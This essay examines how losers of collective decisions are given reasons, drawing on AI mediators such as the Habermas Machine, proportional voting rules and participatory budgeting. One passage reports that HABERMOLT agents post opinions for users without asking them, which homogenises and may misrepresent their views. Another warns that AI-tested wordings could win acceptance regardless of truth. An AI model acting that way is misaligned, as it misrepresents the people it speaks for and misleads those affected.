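Explanations that let a loser check more of the decision also tend to reveal more about other people. Cara's mother can spot the mistake about Ben only if the nursery tells her that he got the morning place. If his high score reflects a parent's illness, she might guess that a parent is ill. In the program Rachmut and colleagues designed, a person's software agent may have to request other agents' constraints before it can answer a question about a schedule. Zehtabi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh in which people preferred explanations that used only information everybody already had.

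Leaving out names does not help much in a small group, since Cara's mother could easily work out which child "another applicant" was. Gal and colleagues protected Spliddit users by changing their housemates' names and altering their valuations by up to 15%. That is reasonable in a study, but an institution that did the same would give a loser false figures to check. It could instead let an independent reviewer see the real figures, although the reviewer might not know that Ben had moved.

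Explanations based on envy-freeness or cutoffs reveal less about other people. Tenant 3 needed to know only her own values and the rents. A school can publish a cutoff without a list of scores, although the cutoff for a very small programme may reveal a recognisable student's score. Chinese authorities often publish the names of students in reserved seats to show that there was no corruption. This protects the students who missed out, but it also reveals who got in with help.

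### When the total is not an answer

Tal may believe that total utility would fall by 13 and still not see why that is a reason to go without the bed. The figure adds up several people's losses, and Scanlon would not allow such a sum as an argument against one person's complaint. Comparing Tal with Ziv works better here, because Ziv would lose 8 and Tal would gain only 2. But Ziv has five items in storage, using 18 units of space, while Tal has two, using 4. Even without the fridge and the table, Ziv would have three items and Tal only the bed.

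Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees had similar doubts about dividing things "purely on the basis of numbers". The numbers also made it harder to object. One participant who was unhappy with her share found this difficult to say because everyone could see that she had rated the item second. In another group, someone wanted to give an item to a person who valued it more, but they dropped the idea after a third person pointed out how much it would reduce the giver's total.

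A contrastive explanation assumes the system's goal, so it can show Tal only that the allocation serves that goal. Zehtabi and colleagues describe a version of the storage problem that also rewards storing more items for whoever has the fewest, but the version they tested counted only total utility. If Tal objects to that goal, the program could solve the problem again with the added reward and list who would lose. The seven people could then discuss how much total utility they would give up for more equality.

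## How an AI mediator can answer dissent

The seven people who share the storage space could hold that discussion through an AI mediator. Nobody can honestly answer a person who disagrees with the mediator's draft without knowing what happened to her view between when she wrote it down and the final version.

### From five opinions to one statement

The Habermas Machine is the mediator with the most published evidence. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in the UK, mostly on groups of about five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never spoke to each other. Each dealt privately with the machine, as the parties to a dispute do when a mediator goes from room to room. One question took about 15 minutes:

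1. Each participant writes an opinion of up to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, called the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each draft.
4. The system turns the predictions into rankings, combines them by a voting rule, and shows participants the drafts that do best.
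5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, then write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts and selects again, this time using the critiques as well. Participants rank the revised drafts and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Suppose four participants want to lower the voting age. The fifth, Ruth, does not, because she expects some teachers to press their politics on pupils. The language model writes two drafts. Draft 1 supports voting at 16 because people who work and pay tax deserve a say. Draft 2 supports it only if schools stay out of election campaigns. The reward model predicts the following levels of agreement, from 1 to 7.

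| Participant | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First supporter | 7 | 6 |
| Second supporter | 7 | 6 |
| Third supporter | 7 | 6 |
| Fourth supporter | 6 | 7 |
| Ruth | 1 | 4 |

The voting rule uses only the order of each person's scores. Three people prefer draft 1 and two prefer draft 2, so draft 1 wins. Draft 2 would have won under a rule that added up the scores, by 29 to 28, or one that compared only the lowest score each draft received. If the system shows participants only the winner, they never see Ruth's worry about schools in a draft.

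*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers tried both rules that add up scores and rules that use rankings in a predecessor of the machine. It explains that adding up scores assumes one person's 7 means the same as another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but they hide that Ruth minds much more than the others do.

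Her view can also be lost at other steps. If the language model never writes anything like draft 2, no vote can select it. The 2024 system did nothing to ensure variety beyond rejecting identical drafts. The reward model may also predict her preferences wrongly, which is more likely if she writes in non-standard English or struggles to explain her view. It could make the same mistake about one of the supporters, and in this example a single wrong prediction would change the winner.

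Ruth has her best chance of changing the draft when she critiques it, because the language model then uses her objection to revise it. But the experiments included only one round of critiques. She has no veto, and when the group ranks the revised drafts she has one vote in five.

### What happened to minority opinions in 2024

The experiments involved 5,734 people and used a version of Chinchilla, a language model that is now long out of date, so a mediator built today might do better or worse. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some instructions and the promise of a bonus, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would compare with professional mediators.

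It matters more to Ruth whether the critiques made a difference. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one about two times in three. To check whether they just preferred what they had put work into, Tessler and colleagues ran another 50 groups in which everybody wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements. The statements that used the critiques still ranked higher.

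The researchers also measured whose opinions the statements reflected. They used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. They then treated the statement's position as a mixture:

statement = *w* × minority position + (1 − *w*) × majority position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The weight of their opinions, *w*, was also 0.29 in the first statements and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions were +1 and the minority's −1, the average statement would have moved from 0.42 to 0.28.

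Critiques gave minorities more than their proportional weight, which is good evidence that the machine did not just write down what most people thought. But *w* measures how far a text leans to one side, and a text can lean less for several reasons. The revision might include Ruth's point about schools, drop a supporter's argument, or become vaguer. Outside raters found no clear difference between the machine and human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view.

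Participants' own opinions moved as well. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and in one set of experiments the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise in another 75 groups, where people only read and rated each other's opinions. In groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, also notes that the revisions incorporated minority critiques, while opinion was more likely to shift toward the majority.

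That shift would be worrying if it came from pressure. The researchers found no sign that participants moved further toward the majority when more of the drafts they saw leaned that way, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view in surveys afterwards. Some minority members probably shifted because they heard a good argument, but others may have tired of being in the minority without quite noticing, which a survey would not detect.

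### Larger groups and absent participants

Dissenting views are easier to overlook among a thousand participants than among five. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that a machine built to win endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements with little content. They suggest dividing the thousand people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level and see where a point had been dropped.

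This arrangement can lose the objections of thinly spread minorities. Suppose 100 of the thousand people share Ruth's worry and one of them sits at every table, outnumbered nine to one. If the tables' statements leave the worry out, it won't be in the machine's input at the next level, and nobody will have counted the 100 people who raised it.

Tessler and colleagues also propose letting participants see the reward model's predictions about them and correct any mistakes. The tool that Fulay and colleagues built at MIT already has a button for this. Its predictions of whether people would support a proposal were right 82% of the time. At that rate, the model would be wrong about roughly one person in a group of five. The reward model in the Habermas Machine does a different job, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason to include the button.

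An AI system can also misrepresent people before any drafting starts. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can later join discussions and write opinions from those notes without asking the user. Opinions written this way resembled each other more (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is identical) than opinions written after an interview on the topic itself (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

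The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and some users may really have agreed with each other. Still, if Ruth's agent had written what such agents usually write about the voting age, her point would have been lost under even the fairest voting rule. The website has two useful safeguards. An agent can add its own draft if an important position seems to be missing, and every week the website emails users about something their agent did that may have misrepresented them.

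### Agreement as the goal

Some critics object to the purpose of the Habermas Machine rather than its accuracy. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator can produce, and whether that agreement is morally inclusive and rational. Palomo Hernández (2025) makes the most detailed case in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, arguing that a discussion run by the machine cannot conclude that the participants' positions are irreconcilable, because the machine fails at its task if it produces no agreement. Yet the fact that people disagree, and what they disagree about, may be a group's most important finding.

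Palomo Hernández also objects that people take part alone. They write twice and evaluate drafts twice, but never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He argues that the machine treats preferences as inputs to process, when deliberation ought to help people work out what their preferences should be. He thinks the designers misread Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher they named it after. Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement but did not require them to reach it, and in 2022 he described consensus as "unattainable".

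Another problem is that endorsing a text is different from consenting to a decision. The researchers asked participants whether they agreed with the group statement. Ruth might give the revised statement 5 out of 7 because it describes the dispute fairly, and remain firmly against voting at 16. A government that counted her 5 as support for the change would be claiming consent she never gave. Or she might dislike the statement and still accept the new law. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) concludes from the work of Volpe, Palomo Hernández and others that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. No decision followed from the statements in the 2024 experiments, so the experiments provide no evidence about losers' consent.

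The machine's designers have answers to much of this. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a statement can reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement". In 2026 they added that a mediator could report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would provide an agenda for a later vote. They regard the machine's statements as proposals that people may criticise or reject. Participating in private also lets Ruth write things that she might not say to four people who disagree with her, though the designers concede that it does little to build trust or empathy between participants.

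The reply about proposals is convincing, since a group can still reopen a question that the machine has summarised. The reply about disagreement is weaker. A language model can write "we agree on school neutrality and disagree on the voting age", but the system will show people that draft only if it predicts they will rank it above a friendlier compromise. Letting participants end the discussion by declaring that they disagree would meet most of the objection.

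Palomo Hernández also complains that the designers define fairness as the greatest total satisfaction. This complaint fits the predecessor better than the 2024 machine, which combines rankings. But as the voting-age example shows, combining rankings can be harder on a lone dissenter than adding up satisfaction.

### Hearing the people on the other side

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Fulay and colleagues attempt this with a tool that drafts no common position.

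The experiment, published in April 2026, tested the tool's two main parts separately. Of the 181 participants, 42 had the AI interview and later used the visualization of the group, with its recordings. Another 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the visualization, and 47 had neither. All voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. They then read that each vote had gone against them.

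People with the visualization had to open three profiles for each proposal, one from a participant with low predicted support, one with medium and one with high. They listened to about six minutes of recordings on average. The next table gives the effects in standard deviations. The last column is the sum of the other three and compares people who had both parts of the tool with people who had neither.

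| Outcome | Visualization alone | Interview alone | Adjustment for having both | Both, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | −0.32 | 0.64 |
| Willingness to abide | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.23 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

Seeing and hearing the other participants increased trust and understanding, though support for the proposals hardly changed. Participants also respected the others more and thought them more rational.

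The effect on willingness to abide was about half as large as the effect on trust, and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). The measure had five questions. The visualization raised agreement with a statement about abiding by these particular decisions by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, though this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. The increase was only 0.14 points on the question closest to losers' consent, which asked whether people would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with.

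The interview made people feel heard, but this result comes largely from one of the measure's three questions. Interviewed participants agreed more strongly that they "felt heard during this process", by about two points out of seven. The interview had no clear effect on answers to the other two questions, which were about whether their input was valuable and whether the proposals reflected their views. The Swedish classroom experiments on voice had a similar result.

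Surprisingly, the interview seems to have cancelled most of the visualization's effect on trust. The visualization raised trust by 0.71 among people who weren't interviewed, but by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among those who were. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so took the loss harder. One interviewee said afterwards that she would assume the others had listened if a proposal passed, but wouldn't feel heard if it failed.

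The interview's apparent effects may have another explanation. Participants who were interviewed had come back a week after a long first session, while the researchers recruited new people for the group without an interview. The two groups may have differed in patience or expectations, and controlling for age, income and politics would not remove those differences. The effects of the interview are therefore less certain than those of the visualization.

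The estimates for the visualization are imprecise because each group had fewer than 50 people. The 90% intervals run from 0.41 to 1.01 for the effect on trust and from 0.04 to 0.64 for the effect on willingness to abide. The decisions were also simulated, and everyone lost. Without winners to compare, the experiment cannot show whether the tool narrows the gap between losers and winners or whether winners would have reported just as much extra trust.

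No one received a good written reason either. All four groups read a short justification, but it amounted to saying that most people had voted the other way. One participant objected, "That's not a reason", and pointed out that it didn't address whether the policy was good for business. Another wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". A paragraph giving the majority's main arguments might have done as much as six minutes of recordings, with far less time and effort. Some people who saw neither part of the tool doubted that the other voters existed, so even a plain table of votes might have produced part of the gain.

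Fulay and colleagues also chose which profiles to display so that most of the support appeared to be on the winning side. People who favoured a $30 minimum wage saw a crowd with average predicted support of 41%, and opponents saw one with 63%. The recordings were genuine, but the selection misrepresented the balance of opinion, which is ethically troubling as well as a problem for the evidence. One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real" until they heard their own recording.

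The selection of what to display matters most for trust. Within the trust measure, the answers that changed most were about whether people trusted the legitimacy of the votes, and a display in which the majority agrees with the result gives people a strong reason to say yes. An honest display would sometimes show a narrow margin, or predictions that contradict the vote. Losers might trust the process less after seeing that, but they would have better grounds for any trust they kept.

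### What a mediator could tell a dissenter

Suppose Ruth's critique worked, and the revised statement supports voting at 16 on condition that schools stay out of campaigns. The statement goes to the council. She has won a sentence and lost the main question, and the mediator could send her a message like this:

> The condition about schools comes from your critique, where you wrote that teachers might press their politics on pupils. When we redrafted the statement ten times without your critique, the condition appeared only once. You also argued that the voting age should stay at 18. Two of our drafts said so, and four of the five participants ranked both of them last. Nobody in this process showed that your argument was wrong. You have until Friday to correct our description of your view. If you still disagree, you can write up to 200 words, which the council will receive unedited on the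 same page as the group's statement.

Ruth learns from the opening sentences where her view was used. Zaghouani proposes two ways to find this out. The first is to compare every clause of the statement with every contribution and score how similar they are. The second is to remove a contribution, generate the statement again and see what changes. Removal is the better test of influence, but language models produce different text each time, so one new draft proves little. Another participant may also have made Ruth's point, in which case removing her critique would change nothing even though the machine had used it.

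A similar calculation can reveal what a statement leaves out. Zaghouani's "erasure" score takes each important critique, finds the clause that resembles it most, and counts the shortfall:

erasure = sum of importance × (1 − similarity to the closest clause)

If Ruth's critique has an importance of 1 and the closest clause has a similarity of 0.3, the critique adds 0.7 to the score. A mediator could reject drafts whose score is too high. This can fail because similar wording can express the opposite view. "We trust teachers to keep their politics out of the classroom" might score as a close match for Ruth's worry while dismissing it. Someone has to read the clause, and Ruth is the obvious person. Zaghouani would let each participant challenge at least three clauses per round, with extra challenges for people whose views are rare in the group.

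The mediator's explanation of why her view did not prevail has to match the step at which the view dropped out. In the message, participants ranked the drafts that kept the voting age at 18 last, so "most people disagreed with you" is true. It would be false if the language model had never written such a draft, or if the reward model had wrongly predicted that nobody would want it. In either case, the operator should rerun the step that failed. To identify that step, the operator has to keep the discarded drafts and the predictions, which a system that displays only the winning statement might otherwise delete.

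Even a true answer of this kind is only a descriptive explanation. The number of people who ranked a draft last is not an argument for votes at 16, and Ruth might reasonably ask for one. The mediator could pass on the reasons her opponents gave, preferably in their own words, as the recordings in the MIT tool do, but it should not make up better ones for them.

The last part of the message offers Ruth a minority statement, a record of her disagreement that goes wherever the group's statement goes. Judges who disagree with a ruling often write something similar. Zaghouani suggests a more modest version, a line in the group's statement that names the conflict the participants could not resolve. The whole group has to approve that line, which makes it useful evidence that both sides see the disagreement the same way, but may also make it too mild to express what Ruth thinks. Having both would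 be safer, with Ruth writing the minority statement or at least approving every word.

Large groups would need some limit, since no council will read 300 separate dissents. The dissenters could use the mediator among themselves to draft one or two joint statements, and the council should learn how many people support each. This would also help with the tables of ten by bringing together the 100 people who share Ruth's worry. In a group of five, however, everybody will guess who wrote the minority statement, so Ruth should be free to decline.

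Nobody has yet tested whether a message like this makes dissenters more willing to accept a decision. Zaghouani proposes a design and a plan for evaluating it but reports no results. The interviews by Fulay and colleagues suggest that losers want several of its elements, including a short reason and a way to reopen the question, but people may ask for an explanation and be no happier once they have it. Even then, the minority statement would be useful, because if the council lowers the voting age and complaints about teachers follow, it will have Ruth's warning on file and will not be able to say that the group was unanimous.

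## Losing repeatedly

Ruth might accept being outvoted on the voting age if the council prints her objection beside the group's statement. If the same four people outvote her on ten questions in a row, her tenth printed objection will mean much less to her, even if every message from the mediator is accurate.

Suppose a community centre with 100 members puts on one event a month for ten months. An AI system collects the members' votes and picks the event with the most support. Seventy members always want a film and 30 always want a concert, so the centre shows ten films.

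Each of these votes is hard to fault, because everybody had one vote, the centre fixed the rule in advance, and the system counted correctly. "Seventy of you wanted the film" is a decent reason in the first month. By the tenth, the concert-lovers can no longer believe that they have a fair chance of winning next time, which is much of what reconciles people to losing a vote. It is also hard to tell them that they have an equal say, since the programme would have been the same if all 30 had stayed at home. Bad luck doesn't explain their losses either. If the system had drawn one member's ballot at random each month, the chance of ten films in a row would have been about 3% (0.7¹⁰).

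The concert-lovers are a permanent minority, and a much larger group could be one too. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out that a fixed group of 51% can decide everything while the other 49% at most break ties.

### Three referendums in Ireland

A preregistered experiment in Ireland measured how people react as their losses add up. In January and February 2019, 2,146 adults voted in three mock referendums on shortening the wait for a divorce, lowering the voting age to 16, and removing a reference to women's life within the home from the constitution. Participants believed that several thousand citizens were taking part. After each vote, the researchers told them at random that the majority had either agreed or disagreed with them. In total, 283 people won all three votes and 256 lost all three.

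Losing the first vote lowered acceptance of the decision by 1.79 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 1.66 to 1.92). That is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the average in the Swedish experiments. Earlier losses made a new loss harder to accept. Among people who lost the third vote, two previous losses reduced acceptance about twice as much as one. Satisfaction with referendums as a way of making decisions also fell steadily with each loss.

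The researchers asked about the political system before and after the three votes. The table shows how the average answers changed.

| Votes lost | Satisfaction with democracy (0 to 10) | Political trust (0 to 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.47 | +0.26 |
| One | +0.61 | +0.13 |
| Two | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| Three | +0.21 | −0.41 |

Only the people who lost all three votes differed significantly from those who won all three. The estimated differences were 0.26 for satisfaction with democracy (95% interval 0.02 to 0.50) and 0.70 for trust (0.15 to 1.24), both less than 3% of the length of the scale. Even effects this small are notable after a few minutes of pretend voting. But everyone who lost twice had also won once, so the experiment can't show whether the third loss or the lack of any win caused the difference. If it was the lack of a win, an institution could prevent much of the harm by making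 sure that nobody always loses.

Participants also rated the procedure as less fair with each loss, although it was the same for everyone. Their ratings declined steadily from the first loss, whereas the researchers had expected them to fall more sharply as losses accumulated. The researchers suggest that losing frustrates people, who protect their self-esteem by blaming the procedure, and that this makes the decision seem less legitimate. Frustration was about four times as high after three losses as after none, but this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary frustration or perceived fairness themselves.

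Someone who keeps losing may also reasonably conclude that the procedure does not work for people like her. Her losses are some evidence of this, and at the community centre she would be right.

The experiment has other limits. The losses were imaginary and came minutes apart, and the order of the three issues never changed. Nobody received reasons for the results, so the idea that a good reason becomes less effective each time an institution repeats it is plausible but still a guess.

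### Proportionality across decisions

Social choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, would judge the ten decisions together. A group that makes up 30% of the members and always agrees should get its way about 30% of the time, which means three concerts. They call this kind of problem perpetual voting. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who eat out every week. Majority voting would always choose pizza, while a proportional rule would choose pizza five times out of eight and curry three times.

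The formal version is a family of standards known as justified representation. Suppose *n* voters make *T* decisions. A group that agrees every time is entitled to *ℓ* of them if

size of the group ≥ *ℓ* × *n* / *T*

At the centre, *n*/*T* is 100/10, or 10, so every ten members who always agree are entitled to one event. The 30 concert-lovers are therefore entitled to three events, but majority rule gives them none.

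Chandak and colleagues distinguish two ways of counting what a group has received. The weaker standard requires only that somebody in the group likes each of the *ℓ* decisions, though it can be a different person each time. Suppose all 30 members like folk music, and ten of them also like jazz, another ten opera and the last ten brass bands. One evening each of jazz, opera and brass would satisfy the weaker standard, though nobody would like more than one of them. The stronger standard requires at least one member to like three of the events.

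A group that agrees on only *k* of the decisions is entitled to less, because *k* replaces *T* in the formula. The concert-lovers would be entitled to two events if they agreed in only seven of the months. Very small groups get no guarantee, so nine members who always agreed could still lose all ten votes.

One method that meets the weaker standard comes from the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén, who proposed it in the 1890s for electing members of parliament. Suppose each event costs 210 tokens, split equally among the people who want it. A film then costs each of its 70 supporters three tokens, and a concert costs each of its 30 supporters seven. Every month the system picks the event whose supporters would each have spent less so far, including their share of the new event.

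| Month | Total per film-lover if film wins | Total per concert-lover if concert wins | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | Film |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | Film |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | Concert |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | Film |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | Film |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | Concert |
| 7 | 15 | 21 | Film |
| 8 | 18 | 21 | Film |
| 9 | 21 | 21 | Concert (tie) |
| 10 | 21 | 28 | Film |

The newer Method of Equal Shares gives everybody 21 tokens at the start and picks the event that requires the fewest tokens from each supporter. It would also produce seven films and three concerts, but the concert-lovers would lose seven times in a row before the film-lovers ran out of tokens. That looks unwise given the Irish results. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) describes a separate guarantee against this, called bounded dry spells, which gives every voter a satisfying outcome at regular intervals.

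Equal Shares can also fail a minority completely. Chandak and colleagues describe a case with the same numbers in which the 30 agree for seven rounds and then each want something different. The majority wins the first seven rounds because its choice costs each supporter less. In the last three, nobody in the minority can afford an event alone, and most of the usual ways of settling the remaining rounds give those to the majority too, which leaves the 30 with no wins and their budgets unspent.

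Proportionality can lower average satisfaction. The average member of the centre likes 7 of the 10 events under majority rule, but only 5.8 under the proportional programme. In simulations by Chandak and colleagues, choosing the most popular option each time always gave the highest average satisfaction, but sometimes left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost nothing. The trade-off was much milder in ballots from real elections in California and Colorado, where one proportional method spread satisfaction more equally and barely lowered the average. But that method needs all the votes in advance, and a club planning month by month would not have them.

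The problem is especially relevant to AI systems that learn what people want and then decide for them. Chandak and colleagues used answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. They trained one model for each of 197 countries and combined the models' votes on 100 dilemmas, selected because the countries disagreed on them. They then compared the results with the choices of a single model trained on answers from all the countries. Although every country had equal weight in its training data, the single model chose the option with the most votes in 84% of cases and did not give minority views a proportional share of the decisions. Proportional voting rules distributed satisfaction much more equally.

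Taking turns doesn't suit every decision. In an example from *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024), a group must decide on two proposals and accept exactly one. One voter wants only the first and the other wants only the second. Each seems entitled to win one of the two decisions, but whichever proposal the group accepts, one voter wins both and the other wins neither. Chingoma and colleagues therefore recognise a complaint only from people who can name a feasible alternative that all of them would prefer, as the concert-lovers easily can.

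The formula also counts every decision equally. A council could let a minority win three votes on park benches and lose the one on its school, and the result would still count as proportional. And a minority should not have to use up its wins to protect its basic rights.

Voters can also cheat by misreporting their preferences, and Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule of this kind can remove every incentive to do so. For example, a concert-lover who also quite likes films does better to hide her liking for films, because she can then enjoy them without losing influence over other decisions.

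### Budgets as explanations

The proportional programme creates new losers. In the third month, 70 members want a film and get a concert, and the system can't tell them that most people voted for it. It has to refer to the earlier months. After the last event, it could send every member the same account:

> Each of you had 21 tokens, and each event cost 210. The 70 people who wanted films each paid 3 tokens per film for seven films. The 30 who wanted concerts each paid 7 tokens per concert for three concerts, so everyone has now used all their tokens.

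Boehmer and colleagues developed this kind of account, which they call a price system, for votes that select several options at once. It is meant to show how over- or underrepresented each voter is, which winning options she helped to select, whose support mattered for each winner, and why a particular option lost. Each voter has a budget that stands for her influence. Her payments show how she used it, and anything left over is influence she could not use. The supporters of a losing option must not have more left between them than the option would have cost.

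If everyone has the same budget and that condition holds, the result meets a demanding standard of proportionality. Suppose the centre had shown eight films and held two concerts. Each film-lover would have spent 24 tokens. With the same budget, each concert-lover would have spent 14 and had 10 left. Together, the 30 concert-lovers would have had 300 tokens left, more than enough for another concert, so no equal budgets can justify that programme.

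Choosing ten films is much harder to defend. The film-lovers would have spent 30 tokens each, while the concert-lovers could have had at most 7 each, because with any more they could have bought a concert. Instead of complaining that "we never get anything", the concert-lovers can make the precise claim that they had less than a quarter of the film-lovers' influence. The same method can also answer a complaint. Boehmer and colleagues mention a district where a city funds no project. Its residents may be underrepresented, or they may have spent their budgets on projects elsewhere in the city that they also supported.

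Boehmer and colleagues tested whether budgets can reveal hidden inequality by simulating 1,000 elections in which some voters secretly had more weight than others. Their main method used only the votes and the winners. In 65% of the elections, the budgets it calculated correlated strongly (above 0.7) with the hidden weights. A simpler method, which splits each winner's cost equally among its supporters, reached that level in 73%. This suggests that an auditor could find a pattern of favouritism, though individual budgets would sometimes be misleading.

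Many price systems can fit the same result, so an institution can choose a flattering one. One method that Boehmer and colleagues examined makes the budgets as equal as possible, and it sometimes produces equal budgets where voters arguably had very unequal influence. Its budgets strongly matched the hidden weights in only 37% of the simulations. An institution should therefore choose both its voting rule and its method of explanation before the vote.

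A price system can also be calculated for a result reached in another way. Lazar would call that a mere justification. At the centre, the tokens determined the programme, so the account both describes how the system decided and gives a reason for accepting the result. That reason still depends on accepting proportionality, so a film-lover who believes the majority should always win can check every figure and remain unconvinced.

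### Explaining two ways to fund city projects

Boehmer and colleagues used simulations and existing data, so their work cannot show how losers would react to a price system. The closest experiment concerns participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Under a method called Equal Shares, each voter controls an equal share of the money, and a project wins only if its supporters' shares can cover its cost.

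*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 180 students in Zurich voted on 24 fictional projects and then compared a result from each method. On a five-point scale, they rated the Equal Shares result as fairer (3.61 against 2.99) and were more satisfied with it (3.44 against 2.83). The researchers then gave each student one of three explanations and asked about fairness again. The next table gives the ratings on a scale from −2 to +2.

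| Explanation | Equal Shares: before | Equal Shares: after | Most votes: change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How each method works | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| How much of the spending went to projects that each voter supported | 0.63 | 0.80 | From slightly negative to slightly positive |
| How the money was divided among districts and types of project | 0.64 | 0.97 | From about zero to −0.31 |

Among students who read how the methods work, only 49% said they understood Equal Shares well, compared with 87% for the usual method. They still thought Equal Shares fairer, and their opinion of it rose the most. People evidently don't need to follow every step of a procedure to judge it fair. These students may have needed to know only that everyone controls an equal part of the money. The explanation by district made the usual method look worse, so a clear explanation can also help people see a rule's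 flaws.

Students who got more of their own projects under the usual method tended to rate it as fairer. Yang and colleagues found no significant link for Equal Shares, an encouraging sign that people who got little did not judge the method less fair because of it. But the results were fictional, and the students saw those of both methods side by side, which people who lose by real decisions seldom do. Every group received an explanation, so some of the rise in ratings may have come from being asked twice. The study did not measure acceptance or reactions to repeated losses.

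The Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares in 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs, or about 29 francs for each of its 1,703 voters. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the usual method would have funded seven. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that even voters who did not win found the new methods fairer. This is better evidence than a fictional vote would provide, because the projects were real. However, only 808 people answered the survey after the vote, and satisfied voters may have been more willing to reply.

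Funding more projects can mean dropping a popular one. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found that Equal Shares often rejects some of the four most popular projects when the usual method would have funded them. Supporters of a rejected project can truthfully say that it got more votes than many of the winners. In *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024) propose giving such projects a better chance by letting voters overspend their shares by a limited amount. That would make the outcome easier to defend to these supporters, but harder to justify to everyone else as the result of equal budgets.

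A private foundation in the Swiss city of Winterthur that lets residents distribute some of its arts funding has since put the budget explanation into practice. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents distributed 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposed cultural projects in 2025. Part of the virtual money belonged to individual residents and part to groups that assessed the projects against shared aims, such as inclusion. Each funded project came with a "voting receipt" that showed how much of its cost each source had covered. The residents could inspect the results on the day of the decision. They had also helped to design the process and spent several sessions on it, so they were probably readier to trust a receipt than a rejected applicant would be.

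## Acceptance won by bad reasons

The residents of Winterthur could check their voting receipts, but an institution that only wants people to accept its decisions needn't give them anything to check, because losers may accept a reason that is empty, one-sided or untrue. AI makes this more tempting, because an institution that uses it to write to thousands of people can test different wordings and keep whichever brings the fewest complaints, whether or not it is true.

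Suppose four nurses on a hospital ward ask for Christmas Day off, and the ward can spare only one. An AI system gives the day to Dora.

| Nurse | Years on the ward | Young children | Worked last Christmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Amir | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | 15 | No | Yes |
| Carl | 9 | Yes | No |

Beth has worked on the ward longest, and she wants to know why she missed out.

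### Empty reasons

The ward could reply that it allocated Christmas leave "according to the leave criteria". This is a placebic explanation, one that has the form of a reason but gives no information about the decision. The idea comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a university library and asked to go first, giving no reason, an empty one or a real one. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

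| Reason | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small requests out of habit if they hear something that sounds like a reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

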